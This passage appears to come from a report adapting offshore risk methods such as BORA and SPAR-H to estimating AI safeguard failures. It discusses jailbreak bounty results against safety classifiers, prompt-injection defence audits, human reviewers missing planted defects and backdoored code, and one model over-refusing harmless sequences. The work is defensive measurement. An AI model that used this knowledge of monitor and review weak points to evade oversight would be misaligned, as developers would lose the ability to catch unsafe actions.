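A classifier that misses one harmful wording in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 randomly chosen wordings without a miss. But an attacker who searches until they find a missed wording can then reuse it, which raises the classifier's failure probability against that attacker from 0.0001 to nearly 1. More trials from the same pool of wordings would tighten the bound on the average failure rate, but would not make it a better estimate of the failure probability against such an attacker.

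Jackson and colleagues describe a gap between what evaluations measure, usually under controlled and simplified conditions, and what risk models need. The Frontier Model Forum adds that safeguards can lose effectiveness as attackers develop new methods, and that many developers compensate by giving testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have.

The effort an attacker needs to find a way past the safeguards is a more useful quantity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this effort for several generations of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it obtained an answer that met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's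 answer. Language models graded the answers.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |

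The newer designs appear to have halved the rate, but the counts are small. The single classifier had only two findings, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand, which easily includes the old system's rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards for the two-stage test.

An analyst can convert these rates into an average probability by specifying the attacker's effort. At 0.009 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, an attacker as skilled as the testers has roughly an 8% chance of finding one with 10,000 queries and close to a 60% chance with 100,000. These probabilities already account for the model's own refusals, because an attack counted only if it got past both the classifier and the refusal training. Multiplying them by a separate failure rate for refusal training would count that barrier twice.

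Cunningham and colleagues report over 1,700 hours of testing on the final production system in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that reliably obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. By the 3/*n* rule, testers of this kind would find at most about one every 570 hours. The restriction to this kind of tester is important, because experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, although nobody in the programme did.

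The paper reports a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic. This rate measures how often the classifier interrupts customers, nearly all of whom are presumably harmless, and it can't be used to estimate how many attacks get through.

Other published figures depend heavily on what counts as a success. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. On 3,479 malicious records, the detection rate for a single run was either 94.77% or 0.80%, depending on how the system's decisions were counted. The audit recommends reporting outright denials and referrals separately. A barrier diagram should also separate them, because a referral stops an attack only if the recipient acts on it.

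*BioFirewall* (2026), which used three Claude models to screen genetic sequences, shows a similar problem with refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 also refused 38% of the harmless sequences, compared with 7% for Opus 4.8. According to the paper, a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a hazard. A refusal counts as a success for the barrier if the surrounding software blocks all sequences that the model declines to assess, and as a failure if the software lets them through.

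Many published results are unusable. A classifier's miss rate depends on the threshold its operator chooses, since a stricter setting catches more attacks but also interrupts more customers. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences against poisoned documents in search-based AI systems and found 12 with no published false-positive rate at the setting their developers deploy. Without that rate, an analyst can't tell whether a low miss rate comes from a setting that any business would tolerate.

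### Human error probabilities

A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. BORA's recommended values come from five sources. The oldest is Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for US nuclear power plants, and the newest is a 1998 course. Haugen and colleagues acknowledge that there are few sources, some are old, and the original tasks and working conditions may not match those offshore. They defend the values by arguing that basic human behaviour changes little over time.

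Most of the human errors in the running example have a rough counterpart in BORA's tables. The matches are suggestions, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI work.

| Event in the running example | Closest task in BORA | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer leaves the connection open | Leaving a valve in the wrong position | 0.05 | 0.01–0.1 |
| Engineer skips the check | Omitting a task due weekly or less often | 0.01 | 0.002–0.05 |
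| Engineer works from memory | Not using the checklist | 0.005 | 0.001–0.01 |
| Engineer uses the checklist but overlooks the connection | Using the checklist incorrectly | 0.1 | 0.02–0.2 |
| Engineer overrides a warning | Violating a procedure to reconfigure equipment | 0.007 | 0.0006–0.08 |
| Engineer tests the wrong environment | Selecting the wrong valve | 0.003 | 0.001–0.01 |

The values for skipping, overriding and selecting come from the raw data in BORA's appendix, because the recommended list doesn't cover them. The average for overriding is the geometric mean of the published range's endpoints. The range for selecting the wrong valve runs from a clearly labelled valve that stands apart from similar ones, at the low end, to a badly labelled valve among others that look alike, at the high end. Engineers choosing between carelessly named test environments are probably nearer the high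 end.

BORA gives no probability for a checklist that contains an error or leaves out the connection. The analyst can check the current checklist by reading it, and needs a probability only for future versions.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The source entries for "not using the procedure" range from 0.001 to 0.07, even after excluding two theoretical limits of human performance, and Haugen and colleagues chose 0.005 by judgement. They doubled the figure for using a procedure incorrectly from 0.05 to 0.1 when the document was a checklist, because they assumed people pay less attention to checklists. For a checker who tolerates a discrepancy, the appendix gives a hundredfold range, from 0.0012 to 0.12. The second engineer's 0.1 is near the top of that range, so it is a cautious choice.

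The appendix also contains mistakes that an analyst could copy. One entry reports 20 wrong selections in 11,490 opportunities, a rate of 0.0017, but the printed probability is 0.0002. Several tables give one task an upper value of 0.017, which is below its middle value of 0.07, while another table gives the upper value as 0.17.

Haugen and colleagues assumed that people make fewer errors as they gain competence and as the equipment gives them more feedback. They set the error rate for fitting bolts at 0.005, a tenth of the rate for valves, partly because a mechanic can tell from the torque wrench whether a bolt is tight. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's work gets no such feedback and may never learn of a mistake. This suggests that the reviewer's error rate is at least as high as the rate for valves, although the two kinds of work are very different.

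Recent experiments support that suspicion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed them. Their detection rate varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked a log of an agent's actions and missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

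Neither study gives a miss rate for trained staff in a real deployment, but they show that reviewers' confidence is a poor basis for estimating one. They also show the need for separate probabilities that the reviewer did the check and that the check could have revealed the problem, and activity logs can supply only the first.

Content moderation, security alert triage and ordinary code review are closer to AI oversight than valve work is. Before using a miss rate from any of them, an analyst should ask how often the reviewers met a real problem, because people tend to miss what they rarely encounter. A moderator may see forbidden posts every hour, while an auditor of AI agents may go a year without seeing an attempt at sabotage. The analyst should also check that the evidence is comparable, since a moderator can see the forbidden post itself, but the log an auditor reads may not show what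 the agent did wrong. Miss rates from code review probably transfer best to oversight of agents that write code, provided somebody had tried to hide the defects.

The analyst also needs to know who decided that something was a miss. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged how risky 125 agent actions were and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers who disagree about which actions are dangerous will calculate different miss rates from the same records.

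### Working without an industry average

BORA's score C stands for the industry average, so the method needs that average. Norwegian platforms use similar equipment and report their larger leaks to one regulator. AI developers have no agreed average for any of the events in these diagrams. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes the lack of historical data on AI and finds that most published risk estimates measure only what models can do, which is only an input to a risk calculation. Jackson and colleagues add that incidents are reported selectively and that the records often omit which tools or capabilities were involved. The available substitutes are the developer's own history, expert judgement, and wide ranges.

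**A developer's own history** is the best evidence for events that happen often. Logs show skipped checks and service outages but not missed problems, so the developer has to measure those using cases with known answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests inserting synthetic failures and known-bad outputs into the stream of actions awaiting human approval, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 30 of 200, the miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. This also avoids the disagreement over labels, because whoever planted the flaw knows it is there.

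*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of a company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither the AI monitors nor the staff detect. This share measures the whole chain of barriers, including any tendency of monitors and staff to miss the same flaws. It can't show which barrier to improve, so a developer should also record the result at each stage. Planted flaws are also limited because they resemble problems somebody has already thought of.

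Using a company's own data changes what the scores mean. If tired, hurried reviewers produced the 15%, that number already reflects their fatigue and haste, and an analyst who raises it because the company scores badly on time pressure will count the same condition twice. C therefore has to mean "conditions as they were when we collected the data". The adjusted figures can then show whether the company is getting better or worse, but they can't be compared with those of another developer that has its own baseline.

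**Expert elicitation**, the structured collection of probability judgements, is most useful for quantities that can have no record, such as the number of capable attackers next year. Jackson and colleagues recommend an experienced facilitator and a structured process. In practice, the facilitator defines the event exactly, supplies any available data, and asks each expert separately for a low, a middle and a high value. The group then discusses the differences and revises its answers. The facilitator can check calibration with questions whose answers are known. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities, about nine should contain the true value.

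How the analyst combines the experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates. If three experts give 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.037 and the geometric average is 0.01. The ordinary average suits an analyst who thinks any of the experts could be right and doesn't want to dismiss the most worried, while the geometric average treats the three estimates as noisy readings of a single value. The analyst should state which average was used next to the result.

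Participants in a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues thought that few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give meaningful estimates. Skilled general forecasters might fill some of the gap, though participants doubted this would work for highly technical questions. Language models can also simulate experts, and some of their estimates correlate well with human ones. They are cheap and always available, but asking an AI system how likely AI safeguards are to fail is circular, and there is little real data to check the answers against. Human and simulated experts both do badly without data to start from, so elicitation can't replace the tests and planted flaws.

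Ranges are the most honest choice when neither data nor credible experts are available. The analyst enters a low and a high value and calculates the result with both. However, uncertainty grows quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If two independent human checks each fail between 2% and 20% of the time, both fail together between 0.04% and 4% of the time. That hundredfold range is too wide for a manager to compare with a fixed limit on risk.

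Ranges can still settle many practical choices. Adding a second engineer whose check fails between 2% and 20% of the time would cut the number of open connections by a factor of 5 to 50, if the two engineers' errors are independent. A better network test that misses half as many open connections would halve the number. The second engineer is the better choice at both ends of the range, so the developer doesn't need a more exact figure.

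## Choosing the organisational factors and weighting them

The average probabilities assume ordinary working conditions. To adjust them for a particular company, the analyst has to decide which influencing factors act on each basic event and how strongly. *Quantitative risk modelling in the offshore petroleum industry* (2019), a review of BORA and related methods, raises the questions of which factors affect the risk, how they do so, and how much each contributes. An analyst can learn a good deal about the first two by watching people work, but has to rely mostly on expert judgement for the third.

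### BORA's list and its AI counterparts

Haugen and colleagues listed 30 factors in five groups. For each basic event, they drew a diagram of the factors that act on it, and they checked the diagrams with oil company staff. The AI counterparts below are suggestions.

| Group | Examples from BORA | Possible AI counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Competence, workload, fatigue | Reviewers' training, alerts per shift, nights on call |
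| Task | Time pressure, task complexity, tools | Release dates, length of an agent's log, quality of the log viewer |
| Technical system | Human-machine interface, feedback from the system, technical condition | Clear names for test environments, warnings on the approval screen, age of a classifier |
| Administrative control | Procedures, work permits, documentation | Review guidelines, approval to start a risky evaluation, current network diagrams |
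| Organisation | Programmes (whether anyone requires a check at all), work practice, supervision, communication, management of changes | Rules on which actions need human approval, review habits, follow-up by team leads, handling of model updates |

Some of BORA's factors, such as spare parts and material properties, have no obvious counterpart in AI deployment. Others have such similar names that an AI team could confuse them. Haugen and colleagues define workload as the sum of all a person's tasks, time pressure as pressure on one specific task, and fatigue as the effect of factors such as night shifts and overtime. For example, a reviewer whose only task is one urgent approval is under time pressure but has a light workload.

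A factor belongs on an event's list only if someone can explain how it makes that event more likely. For example, poor communication could mean that the second engineer doesn't know the environment is ready, so nobody checks it. That explanation also identifies the event, which is the missed check. A general claim such as "poor communication affects everything" doesn't count as an explanation.

### How the human factors act

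The weights quoted here come from the last of BORA's three case studies. For each event they sum to 1.

Supervision mainly affects whether people do the checks they are supposed to. If a team lead looks every week for test environments without a second engineer's signature, the engineers know that somebody will notice a skipped check. BORA's experts gave supervision a weight of 0.27 on a skipped third-party check, but none on a checker who follows the checklist and still misses the fault. In the running example, supervision therefore belongs with "the second engineer skips the check" and "the second engineer works from memory", but not with "overlooks the connection", since a weekly follow-up is unlikely to make anyone more observant.

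Workload and fatigue, by contrast, together received 0.36 of the weight on missing a fault while using the checklist and none on skipping the check. They cause missed faults by reducing attention. For example, a reviewer with 200 flagged conversations to clear before the end of a shift may stop reading after the first screen of each. Staffing is not on BORA's list, but a shortage of staff raises workload, fatigue and time pressure together. The analyst should record it as their common cause rather than add it as a fourth factor.

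Under time pressure, people drop steps they can skip without immediate consequence. Suppose evaluation results are due at a release meeting on Friday, and on Thursday evening the network test reports an open connection. An engineer who expects false alarms may override the warning. But a deadline does not make the testing tool more likely to fail.

Competence matters where someone has to recognise a problem, for instance when writing the checklist, reading a log or picking the right environment. A second engineer who knows the model well but not the network may not realise that an internal proxy server offers a route to the internet. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue in *AI and Human Oversight* that people who oversee AI need rigorous training, regular reviews and enough authority to challenge its output. Although this claim is argued rather than measured, authority probably deserves its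 own entry, because a well-trained reviewer who is not allowed to block a release needs a different remedy from one who can't understand the log.

Work practice covers a team's habits. On some teams, engineers approve each other's environments without checking them, because nobody can remember a check that found anything. They do this even in quiet weeks, which distinguishes the habit from the effect of a deadline.

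### Maintenance and change management

BORA divides maintenance quality among several factors rather than one, including the technical condition of the equipment and the programmes that require maintenance. For a skipped maintenance round on valve seals, supervision and "support systems" (the quality of data systems such as SAP) received the highest weights, 0.24 each. A comparable AI failure might be a classifier that nobody retrains because no system has created the task.

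Software doesn't corrode, but it can become less effective as the things around it change. An AI developer should look for three kinds of neglect, all of which act on the functionality branch of a fault tree:

- **Late retraining of classifiers.** Without recent examples of attacks, a classifier becomes more likely to fail because "it cannot recognise this type of disguised answer".
- **Stale tests.** The network test in the running example tries a fixed list of routes to the internet. If another team adds a server for downloading software packages, the test continues to pass without trying the new route. A long record of passes may then make people more confident in the test as it becomes less useful.
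- **Rules that lag behind model updates.** A monitoring rule may look for a particular download command. If the next model writes a short script to do the same job, the rule no longer matches anything.

Change management concerns whether someone checks the barriers whenever the company makes a change. It can also affect the initiating event. For example, a revised set-up script that leaves the connection open by default would cause the error in every new environment.

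Maintenance and change management overlap, so the analyst needs a way to separate them. If a monitoring rule is out of date because nobody told the monitoring team about the new model, the failure belongs to change management. If the team knew about the model but had not updated the rule, the failure belongs to maintenance.

BORA's list of factors includes management of changes, but the published tables give it no weight for any event, so an analyst who copied the weights would leave it out. That may be reasonable for an offshore platform whose equipment stays the same for years. AI developers replace their models far more often, so the factor probably matters more to them, although no one seems to have measured this.

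### Turning importance ratings into weights

A weight answers a narrow question: how much would the probability of this event change if this factor went from the best state in the industry to the worst? BORA's experts answered it in workshops, one basic event at a time:

1. Each expert rates the importance of each factor alone, on a scale of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2.
2. The group compares the ratings and discusses them until it agrees on one for each factor.
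3. The analyst divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings for that event, so that the weights add up to 1.

Haugen and colleagues work through this for the skipped third-party check:

| Factor | Agreed rating | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work practice | 10 | 10/22 | 0.45 |
| Supervision | 6 | 6/22 | 0.27 |
| Communication | 4 | 4/22 | 0.18 |
| Time pressure | 2 | 2/22 | 0.09 |

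If the worst conditions overall made a skipped check ten times as likely as average, the worst work practice alone would make it about five times as likely, and the worst time pressure alone would make it less than twice as likely.

The highest rating on the scale is only five times the lowest, so the experts cannot record that one factor matters twenty times as much as another. It is therefore better to leave out a factor that hardly matters than to rate it 2.

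Experts also tend to judge a factor's current state instead of its importance. An engineer whose team has always had excellent supervision may call supervision unimportant because it never causes trouble, but the quality of a company's supervision is scored later. The facilitator can prevent this mistake by describing the factor at its best and at its worst before anyone writes down a rating.

The individual ratings are worth keeping because a reviewer of the analysis would want to know where the experts disagreed. If three experts rate time pressure 10, 6 and 2 and then settle on 6, the agreed number doesn't show that disagreement.

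### What workload does to reviewers

The best evidence on workload in AI-related work comes from code review, where a colleague checks a proposed change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

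| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. This suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and that work beyond it gets a quick approval or no review.

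These numbers don't translate directly into a weight. They come from one company, and He and colleagues report the review trends descriptively, with no comparison group. The company had also begun sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the increase belongs to the event "the plan requires no human check", a management decision, and only part to "the reviewer skips the check". The demand to double output probably increased time pressure as well as workload, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Some reviewers who approved without comment may also have read the code carefully.

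The company also didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and incidents. Their study shows that the amount of checking fell as workload rose, but it can't show how many more problems got through.

Data from AI developers themselves are more limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Pull requests with traceable AI use typically received human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Public repositories may differ from the internal systems that run a developer's safeguards, where a missed problem could do more harm.

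Two studies give reasons to doubt a company's claim that an AI reviewer has solved its workload problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. The quality of incoming work matters too. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about a quarter of respondents called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem. The analyst should therefore judge workload by the length of the review queue rather than by whether the company has bought an AI reviewer.

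BORA's experts gave workload no weight for skipped checks, but the code review figures suggest that it should have some weight in AI oversight. If an AI panel kept BORA's four ratings and added workload at 8, the ratings would sum to 30, and the weights would be 0.33 for work practice, 0.27 for workload, 0.20 for supervision, 0.13 for communication and 0.07 for time pressure.

### Fixed multipliers as an alternative

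Human reliability analysts in the nuclear industry often use a published table of multipliers instead of holding workshops. The best documented example is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, such as working out what an alarm means, and 0.001 for action, such as operating a switch. The analyst then multiplies the starting probability by the table's value for each condition that differs from normal. HEART and CREAM are similar European methods.

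Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced where the numbers came from. Many go back to THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook. These are some of the values in the first version, from 1995:

| Condition | Multiplier | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| High stress, adequate time | 5 | THERP values for responding to several alarms at once |
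| High stress, ample time | 2 | The same, with fewer alarms |
| Little experience and poor training | 10 | THERP values for novices under stress |
| No written procedure | 10 | Loosely THERP, which gives a factor of 2 |
| Poor communication and teamwork | 10 | Judged to be as bad as poor training or missing procedures |
| Person unfit for duty | 25 | A deliberately cautious judgement |

The developers later split the combined factor for stress, workload and complexity into three and recalibrated some multipliers, so anyone applying the method should use the values from the 2005 edition. That edition also credits unusually good conditions with multipliers below 1, which Boring and Blackman say come from expert judgement and have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data.

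The multipliers for time and stress have a traceable source, although it describes operators in nuclear control rooms. The multiplier for communication and teamwork, the closest of these to BORA's work practice factor, is based on an analogy. BORA's weights rest entirely on expert judgement, but the experts knew the work in question. Neither method has been tested on people who review AI conversations or approve an agent's actions.

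The two methods also combine factors differently, which can matter more than the individual numbers. SPAR-H multiplies them, so with the 1995 values, an inexperienced and poorly trained crew under high stress with poor teamwork has a combined multiplier of 10 × 5 × 10, or 500. This gives an error probability of 0.5 for an action but 5 for a diagnosis, which is impossible, so the analyst needs a cap or a correction. BORA takes a weighted average, which cannot exceed the upper limit the experts set for the event.

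An average has the opposite weakness, because several acceptable factors can hide a disastrous one. SPAR-H sets the probability of error to 1 when there isn't enough time to do the task. Suppose an on-call engineer needs ten minutes to shut down an agent that can copy confidential files out in two. Good training and supervision won't help, but in a weighted average they would still lower the estimated probability of error. An analyst who uses BORA's approach should treat "too little time to respond" as a basic event in the fault tree and include time pressure as a weighted factor only when the person could still succeed.

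Fixed multipliers take less work and make it easier to compare analyses by different people. Weights suit AI work better for now, because they let the analyst include conditions that no nuclear table covers, such as outdated monitoring rules. If a company can't hold a workshop, SPAR-H still provides a rough check on the size of an effect.

### How the weighting goes wrong

**Double counting** happens when two or more factors describe the same condition. Suppose a panel rates time pressure, workload, fatigue and competence at 6 each for one event, so that each has a weight of 0.25. If the first three are bad only because the team is short of staff, that shortage accounts for 0.75 of the total weight. If the panel had treated the shortage as a single factor rated 6, it would account for 0.50. It can be a sign of double counting when experts give the same reason for two ratings, or when the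 scores of two factors always rise and fall together. The panel can fix the problem by merging the factors or by defining them so that one can change without the other.

SPAR-H has the same problem. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that its factors may not act independently or multiply as the method assumes. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) addresses this. Haugen and colleagues call their own treatment of dependence between factors simplistic, but argue that a sophisticated model is not worth the effort when nobody knows the mechanisms well. That is fair, but their approach leaves the analyst to catch overlaps by hand.

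**Too many factors** make an analysis insensitive. Because the weights must sum to 1, each new factor takes weight from the others, as workload did in the AI panel above. BORA's second case study used eight factors for a technician's failure to carry out a self-check, and none had a weight above 0.17. If the upper limit is ten times the average, the strongest factor in its worst state would make the event only about 2.5 times as likely. In the third case study, which used three factors, the strongest could make the event six times as likely. Nearly equal weights usually mean that the experts couldn't decide which factors mattered. Four or five factors per event is probably a better limit than the ten BORA allowed in its later case studies.

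**Weights that differ between workshops** are harder to deal with. The three case studies gave these weights for the skipped self-check:

| Factor | Case study 1 | Case study 2 | Case study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work practice | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Time pressure | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Supervision | – | – | 0.33 |
| Work permit | 0.23 | – | – |
| Competence | – | 0.17 | – |
| Five other factors | – | 0.48 | – |

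A manager using the first workshop's weights would relax deadlines, whereas one using the third's would improve supervision. For the skipped third-party check, the weight of time pressure also fell from 0.38 in the first case study to 0.09 in the third. Some of this variation may be real, because the case studies covered different jobs, but the workshops also defined the event slightly differently and selected factors in different ways. Three case studies are too few to tell how much of the variation comes from the work and how much from the workshop participants.

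Haugen and colleagues had hoped to recommend default weights for companies that couldn't hold workshops, but their report offers none because they never gained access to enough installations to establish them. An AI developer has even less existing work to draw on and will have to produce its own weights.

As a precaution, the developer can have two groups rate the factors separately and run the calculation with each set of weights. If both sets favour the same improvement, the disagreement has no practical effect. If they don't, the developer's records may help settle it. Suppose engineers skip 2% of second checks in ordinary weeks and 8% in the week before a release. With an upper limit of ten times the average, a weight of 0.09 on time pressure can't account for even a doubling, so this fourfold increase suggests that the weight is too low. Before raising the weight, the developer would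 have to check that the engineers weren't also working more overtime that week.

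## Scoring the factors and collecting the data

Once the factors have weights, the analyst has to score their state at a particular company. This step relies on internal records more than any other step does. To score the time pressure on the second engineer's check, for example, the analyst has to find out how long the engineer usually had for it. That information is probably in a calendar and a ticketing system that nobody outside the company can open.

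### What each letter means

Haugen and colleagues adapted their six-letter scale from TTS, a scheme for auditing the technical safety of Statoil's offshore installations. In BORA's general description, the grades compare a platform with the rest of the industry. A is the best, C is average, D is slightly worse than average, E is considerably worse than average, and F is the worst.

The people who scored the platform in BORA's second case study used different definitions. A meant conditions significantly better than best practice, B meant best practice, and C meant satisfactory conditions that did not fully meet best practice. F meant significant deficiencies against the minimum regulatory requirements. D and E were defined only as falling between C and F.

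A platform that matched the best in the industry would therefore get an A under the general description but a B in the case study. The two versions of the scale differ even more at the bottom. If every company in an industry meets the legal minimum, the worst of them still gets an F under the general description but could not have received one in the case study. Each letter later becomes a multiplier on a probability, so a different letter changes the final number.

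The remedy is to give every grade an anchor, a description of the observable conditions that earn it. A good anchor names something that two people could look up in the same records and agree on. "Staff are under considerable pressure" is a poor anchor because one scorer could read it as a C and another as an E. "The second engineer had less than four hours for the check in a third of all evaluations" is better because both scorers can check it against the records.

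An anchor should also describe only the condition, not the failures it might cause. If the anchors for time pressure counted skipped checks, the score would already include the probability it is supposed to adjust. The anchors for A and F should match the best and worst states the facilitator described when the experts set the weights.

C stands for the developer's own conditions when it collected its failure data, so it makes sense to write that anchor first, using records from that period, and then work outwards towards A and F. Those two are harder to write because few people know what the best and worst conditions in the industry look like. Staff who have worked at other developers may be the only source.

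The following sample anchors for two factors in the running example use invented numbers, and another company would need its own. In the baseline period, 10% of evaluations left the second engineer less than four working hours for the check, which takes about an hour. The developer had tested every safeguard in the previous three months, and no fix was more than a month overdue.

| Score | Time pressure: evaluations that left less than four working hours for the second check | Maintenance quality: longest time since any safeguard's last full test | Maintenance quality: oldest overdue fix |
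|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Up to 1 month | None overdue |
| B | Up to 5% | Up to 2 months | Up to 1 week late |
| C | Over 5%, up to 15% | Up to 3 months | Up to 1 month late |
| D | Over 15%, up to 30% | Up to 6 months | Up to 2 months late |
| E | Over 30%, up to 60% | Up to 12 months | Up to 6 months late |
| F | Over 60% | Longer, or nobody can produce a record | Later still, or nobody tracks fixes |

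For maintenance quality, a developer gets the best grade for which it meets both limits. A developer that has tested everything in the past two months but has a fix four months overdue scores E. Recent testing doesn't make up for the overdue fix, because a fault found in testing remains until somebody repairs it.

The period being scored matters as much as the wording. Suppose 40 of the year's 200 evaluations fall in the weeks before a release. Half of those 40 leave too little time for the second check, compared with 5% of the other 160. Over the whole year that is 28 evaluations, or 14%, which scores C. But the ordinary weeks alone would score B and the pre-release weeks E, and the company most needs the check to work in the pre-release weeks. The analyst should score the two periods separately and run the calculation for each.

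### One platform scored from four sources

Almost all the offshore companies that commented on the BORA method agreed that analysts should rely on existing studies as far as possible. In the second case study, Haugen and colleagues therefore tried four data sources on the same platform. They calculated a separate result from each one, which makes this the most informative test of data sources in the BORA report.

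| Source | How the analysts used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire from a Norwegian project that tracks offshore risk | Matched questions to factors and compared the platform's answers with the North Sea average | Small adjustments |
| TTS audit reports | Picked out statements about each basic event and graded them | The most useful single source |
| Two or three operations staff | Each graded every factor, then the group agreed on a grade | No adjustment factor above 1 |
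| Investigation reports | Counted how often each basic event had contributed to an incident | The most limited source, with too little data to use systematically |

The questionnaire covered some factors reasonably well and others not at all. The individual factors differed from the North Sea average by more than the combined result did, because good answers on some questions cancelled bad answers on others. When the analysts gave the differences more weight, the final results still hardly changed. Haugen and colleagues thought the questionnaire might not be sensitive enough to show real differences, or the platform might be average. The same survey had shown larger differences in the first case study, so both explanations remain possible.

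The analysts also had to decide which questions were relevant to each factor. Haugen and colleagues recommend that two people do this independently and compare their choices. An AI developer that runs its own survey can avoid much of this problem by writing at least one question for each factor.

**The audit reports** needed more work because the analysts had to rate the relevance of each statement. They gave it a 9 if it concerned the basic event directly, 4 if it concerned similar equipment or was partly relevant, and 1 if it was only a general comment. If several statements described the same problem, they kept only the most relevant one. In an AI company, an auditor might write that the network test does not try the route through the new package server, and elsewhere that several teams keep poor records. The first finding would be rated 9 and the second 1, so the first would determine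 90% of the score from these two statements.

The analysts then estimated how much of the event the statements together covered, and assumed that the rest was average. This is a practical way to handle missing evidence, but it pulls every score towards C. If an audit covers only a third of what matters, even very bad findings lose most of their effect. A reviewer therefore needs the coverage estimates as well as the scores, because a C can mean either that conditions are average or that they are unknown.

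The audits covered technical events well and operational events in part. Their main drawback was their volume, since the same complaint about documentation could appear in several places and an analyst might count it more than once. The official grades applied to whole performance requirements, but the relevant evidence was often a single sentence, so the analysts had to grade many statements themselves. The Singapore Consensus noted that audits of organisational safety are still uncommon among AI developers, so they would find this approach hard to copy at present.

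The staff scores were the quickest to collect. The participants agreed easily, except where someone had misunderstood a factor or an event. But they were reluctant to give low grades, and the worst anyone recorded was a D. After the analysts applied the weights, every basic event came out no more likely than the North Sea average, but the platform's own statistics showed more leaks than average.

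Haugen and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were too optimistic. The leak record is not enough to decide this, because an adjustment factor applies to the probability of an error per job, and a platform with more jobs or more equipment can leak more often even if its crew works carefully. One platform's leak count is also small enough for chance to matter. Optimism is still a plausible explanation, because the experts were grading their own workplace and two of the grades they avoided or rarely used had no definition. Haugen and colleagues suspected that clearer definitions might have led people to use the whole scale.

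An AI company can take some easy precautions. At least one scorer should come from outside the team that runs the safeguard, and each scorer should name the record that supports the grade. The facilitator should also keep everyone's first answers, which the BORA team did not do consistently.

The analysts used the investigation reports to compare each basic event's share of the recorded causes with the share that the average probabilities predicted. If skipped second checks made up 40% of the causes at an AI developer but the model predicted 15%, the analyst would raise the probability of a skipped check directly, without using scores. The analyst would not learn from this why engineers skip the check. The BORA team also had no fixed rule for turning the difference into an adjustment.

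Haugen and colleagues recommended audits and staff judgement as the main sources, with the other two as a check on them. They based this advice on one platform, and nobody compared the four results with the leaks that followed. The case study can therefore show which sources were practical and which contained relevant information, but not which produced the most accurate scores.

### Indicators for an AI deployment

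Scores are easier to defend when they rest on things the company already counts. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (Lee, Landucci and colleagues, 2019) lists such indicators for an offshore production vessel, including overtime, alarms not acknowledged within a minute, overdue inspections, outdated procedures, and temporary repairs that have become permanent. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in AI deployment.

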